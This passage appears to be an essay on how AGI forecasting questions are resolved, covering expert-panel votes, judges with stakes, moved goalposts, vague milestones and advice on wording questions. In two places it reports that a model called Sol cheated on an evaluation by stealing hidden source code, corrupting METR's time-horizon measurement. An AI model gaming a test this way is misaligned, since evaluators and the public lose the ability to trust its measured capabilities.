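### Questions that a vote will answer

Some questions have no checklist. The Forecasting Research Institute's question on AGI has a detailed definition, but the answer depends on whether most of its expert panel agree that such a system exists. The panel's 80% is therefore a forecast of whether most of the panel will agree. Someone who is 90% sure that the system will exist by 2100, and who sees a 10% chance that the panel will fail to agree even if the system exists, should answer 81%.

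An earlier question caused more confusion. In 2025 the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

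Two people can give the same forecast of a panel's vote but disagree about what is likely to happen. Suppose Priya thinks there is a 25% chance of spectacular progress, in which case 90% of the panel would choose "rapid". Otherwise, she expects 10% to choose it. Her average forecast of the vote is 30% (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10%). Tom also forecasts 30%, because he is sure that progress will be hard to classify and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid. Only Priya thinks that most of the panel might choose "rapid", and she gives that a 25% chance. If she had instead reported the single most likely vote, she would have said 10%.

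The institute accepted the point about wording, and by early December its report said that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's writers still defended the method, because a vote makes it possible to score and reward forecasters when no objective answer exists. A vote also has the advantage of letting people weigh evidence that nobody foresaw when they wrote the question.

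Panelists may disagree even about the present. The slow scenario included household robots that make coffee and AI that handles about half of freelance programming jobs lasting around eight hours. A critic thought this was already close to AGI, while the report's writer said some people thought the scenario had been achieved in 2025. If the panel votes in 2030, the result will depend partly on how members interpret the descriptions and on which members remain.

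### Judges with a stake

The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists will vote on a question they have also forecast. Someone who has said "2050" for years may be slow to recognise AGI in 2035, while a colleague who said "2030" may be quick to see it. This could happen without dishonesty, since a reasonable person could go either way in most cases that need a vote. Cotra faced such a case when she gave AI the benefit of the doubt on her mathematics milestone.

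Suppose a question has a 20% chance of ending in a clear yes, a 50% chance of a clear no and a 30% chance of an ambiguous result. If the judge always settles ambiguous cases as "no", the right forecast for "yes" is 20%. If the judge always settles them as "yes", it is 50%. A forecaster who knows how the judge treats ambiguous cases can therefore forecast more accurately than one who knows more about AI.

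Under Metaculus's early rules, a developer's "confident credible statement" that its system met the criteria could be enough, without a demonstration. If people disputed the statement, the question's author and two experts he chose would vote. Brockman's remark about Astra would not have qualified, because he gave an opinion about AGI and didn't mention SATs or video games. Still, a developer that wants to attract investors benefits if a milestone is judged to have been reached. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang, too, had a financial incentive to make his declaration, since Astra was trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips.

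Sceptics can have a stake as well. When the creator of RemNi's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and related prediction markets deleted their account, volunteer moderators had to decide what "AGI" meant in them. One moderator disclosed heavy bets that AGI would not arrive in the next few years. Choosing between two definitions, the moderator leaned towards the one that seemed easier to satisfy, so that nobody could complain of bias. The disclosure was admirable, but overcorrecting also biases the decision, and traders who had bet on the stricter definition would have had reason to object.

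Under an earlier agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's future technology would be restricted if OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that the company had achieved AGI. Microsoft had reason to object, because OpenAI would both make the declaration and gain from it. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, was pushing to remove the clause. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration.

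This was a clear improvement, and better than Metaculus's rule in one respect, because neither company could settle the matter alone. But the announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or what definition they would use. Whoever chose the experts could have largely determined the answer. Formally independent evaluators may also be less independent in practice. METR disclosed that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about Sol that relied on confidential information, though METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions.

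### Moved goalposts and bad tests

Enthusiasts often complain that whenever AI passes a test, sceptics say the test never mattered. Sceptics answer that they have learned the test measured the wrong thing. Each side is sometimes right, and the simplest way to tell which is right in a given case is to check whether the sceptic raised the objection before the result.

By this standard, ARC Prize did not move the goalposts. It says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argued from the start that exams are a poor guide to professional work. However, ARC Prize wrongly expected AI to keep needing more moves than people to solve an unfamiliar game. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer than the typical person on 96% of the levels, and ARC Prize acknowledged the mistake. A sceptic who had made the same prediction and then dismissed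 efficiency as unimportant would have moved the goalposts.

Reinterpreting a test after seeing the result can greatly weaken the evidence it provides. Suppose a sceptic says beforehand that an AGI would pass some test 95% of the time and a lesser system 10% of the time. A pass should then multiply the odds that the system is an AGI by the likelihood ratio, 9.5. If the sceptic decides afterwards that a lesser system would pass 70% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.4, and the pass counts for much less. The smaller ratio would be justified if the sceptic had said 70% in advance.

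In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he helped develop one definition of AGI, then answered the claims about Astra by pointing to the ten tasks in his bet. Marcus published those tasks in 2024, well before Astra existed, so he didn't invent them to escape the result. But he has two published targets and can appeal to the harder one when AI gets close to the easier one. He could fix this by saying which he would accept.

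A late objection can also be correct. Nobody could have objected to Sol's theft of the hidden source code before it happened, but that objection should still count. A late objection is more convincing if it rests on a fact about the test that people can check without knowing who benefits, and if the objector also applies it to earlier results. Someone who discounts Sol's score because it cheated should also discount the score of any other model that cheated, even if they liked that model's low score.

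An objection made before the results are in can still be too broad. Someone who says that no test could ever show AGI will never have to change their mind, so they should have to name some result that would count.

### A target that blurs as it gets closer

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks some of this vagueness is unavoidable. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. From the ground, hikers can see the cloud clearly and sensibly bring ropes for the climb through it. As they approach, the air gets mistier so gradually that they can't say which step took them into the cloud. Later they all agree that they are above it. Ord concludes that AGI is a useful idea for planning from a distance but much less useful close up. He thinks it is already debatable whether AI has reached the cloud.

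Someone deciding whether to prepare for a milestone probably doesn't need to know exactly when it counts as reached. But forecasters want to find out who was right, and they can't if people can date the milestone to any of several years. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, makes a similar complaint about the State of AI Report, whose 2026 edition ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining it. The report's yearly grading sensibly requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, not just the easiest, but that rule can't help when a prediction has no conditions.

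Uncertainty about when a milestone was reached matters more when forecasts are close together. Suppose people could reasonably place the arrival of AGI anywhere between 2027 and 2032. A forecaster who said 2028 and one who said 2031 could each claim to be right, and no judge should rank them on that evidence alone. A forecast of 2050 would clearly be further off. So an ambiguous milestone might show whether the AI Futures Project or the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was closer, but not help settle disputes within the project.

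Ord prefers a threshold based on AI's effects on the world. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These thresholds matter more for planning than a test score does, but they are also imprecise and could be reached years apart. Nobody can directly observe whether an AI *could* take over, so judges would probably argue about that threshold even longer than about AGI.

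### Writing questions that survive a dispute

People who want a question to settle their disagreement should choose the judges before they forecast. Commercial arbitration offers a workable model, in which each side picks one judge and those two pick a third. None of the three should have a financial stake in the answer or have made a well-known forecast about it. The judges could also publish trial rulings on existing systems. If they had to say now whether Astra meets the definition, and why, forecasters would learn what standard the judges apply.

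Fallback rules would have prevented both of the 2026 measurement disputes. A question about ARC-AGI-3 should specify the harness, the spending limit and the official source. The source matters because OpenAI changed several scores in its launch post after publishing it, and the Astra score it gave journalists beforehand was 98.6%, not the 99.99% in the live post. A question about time horizons needs rules for how to treat cheating and what happens if METR declares its own figure unreliable. Cancelling the question is fairest if the measurement fails for reasons unrelated to the model's capability. Sol's capability probably did contribute to the failure, since cheating was most disruptive on the longest tasks, so perhaps the question should resolve to a range instead.

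Splitting a big milestone into several also helps. If a system had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of Metaculus's four conditions by some date, it would have only a 41% chance of meeting all four. A single forecast for all four can't show whether the forecaster doubts AI's ability to converse, do mathematics or play an old video game. Four separate questions would show this, and a dispute over the SAT would affect only one of them.

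Questions about consequences avoid much of the argument over what counts as intelligence. People who disagree about the definition of AGI can still forecast how many Americans will have jobs in 2032, or whether an AI company will still employ human researchers. But consequences can also be poor measures of AI capability. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, which a company could earn from a very good but narrow product. Employment can change for other reasons, such as a recession. Consequences also arrive late, so a minister who waits for a clear answer until half of all workers have lost their jobs will have very little time to act on it.
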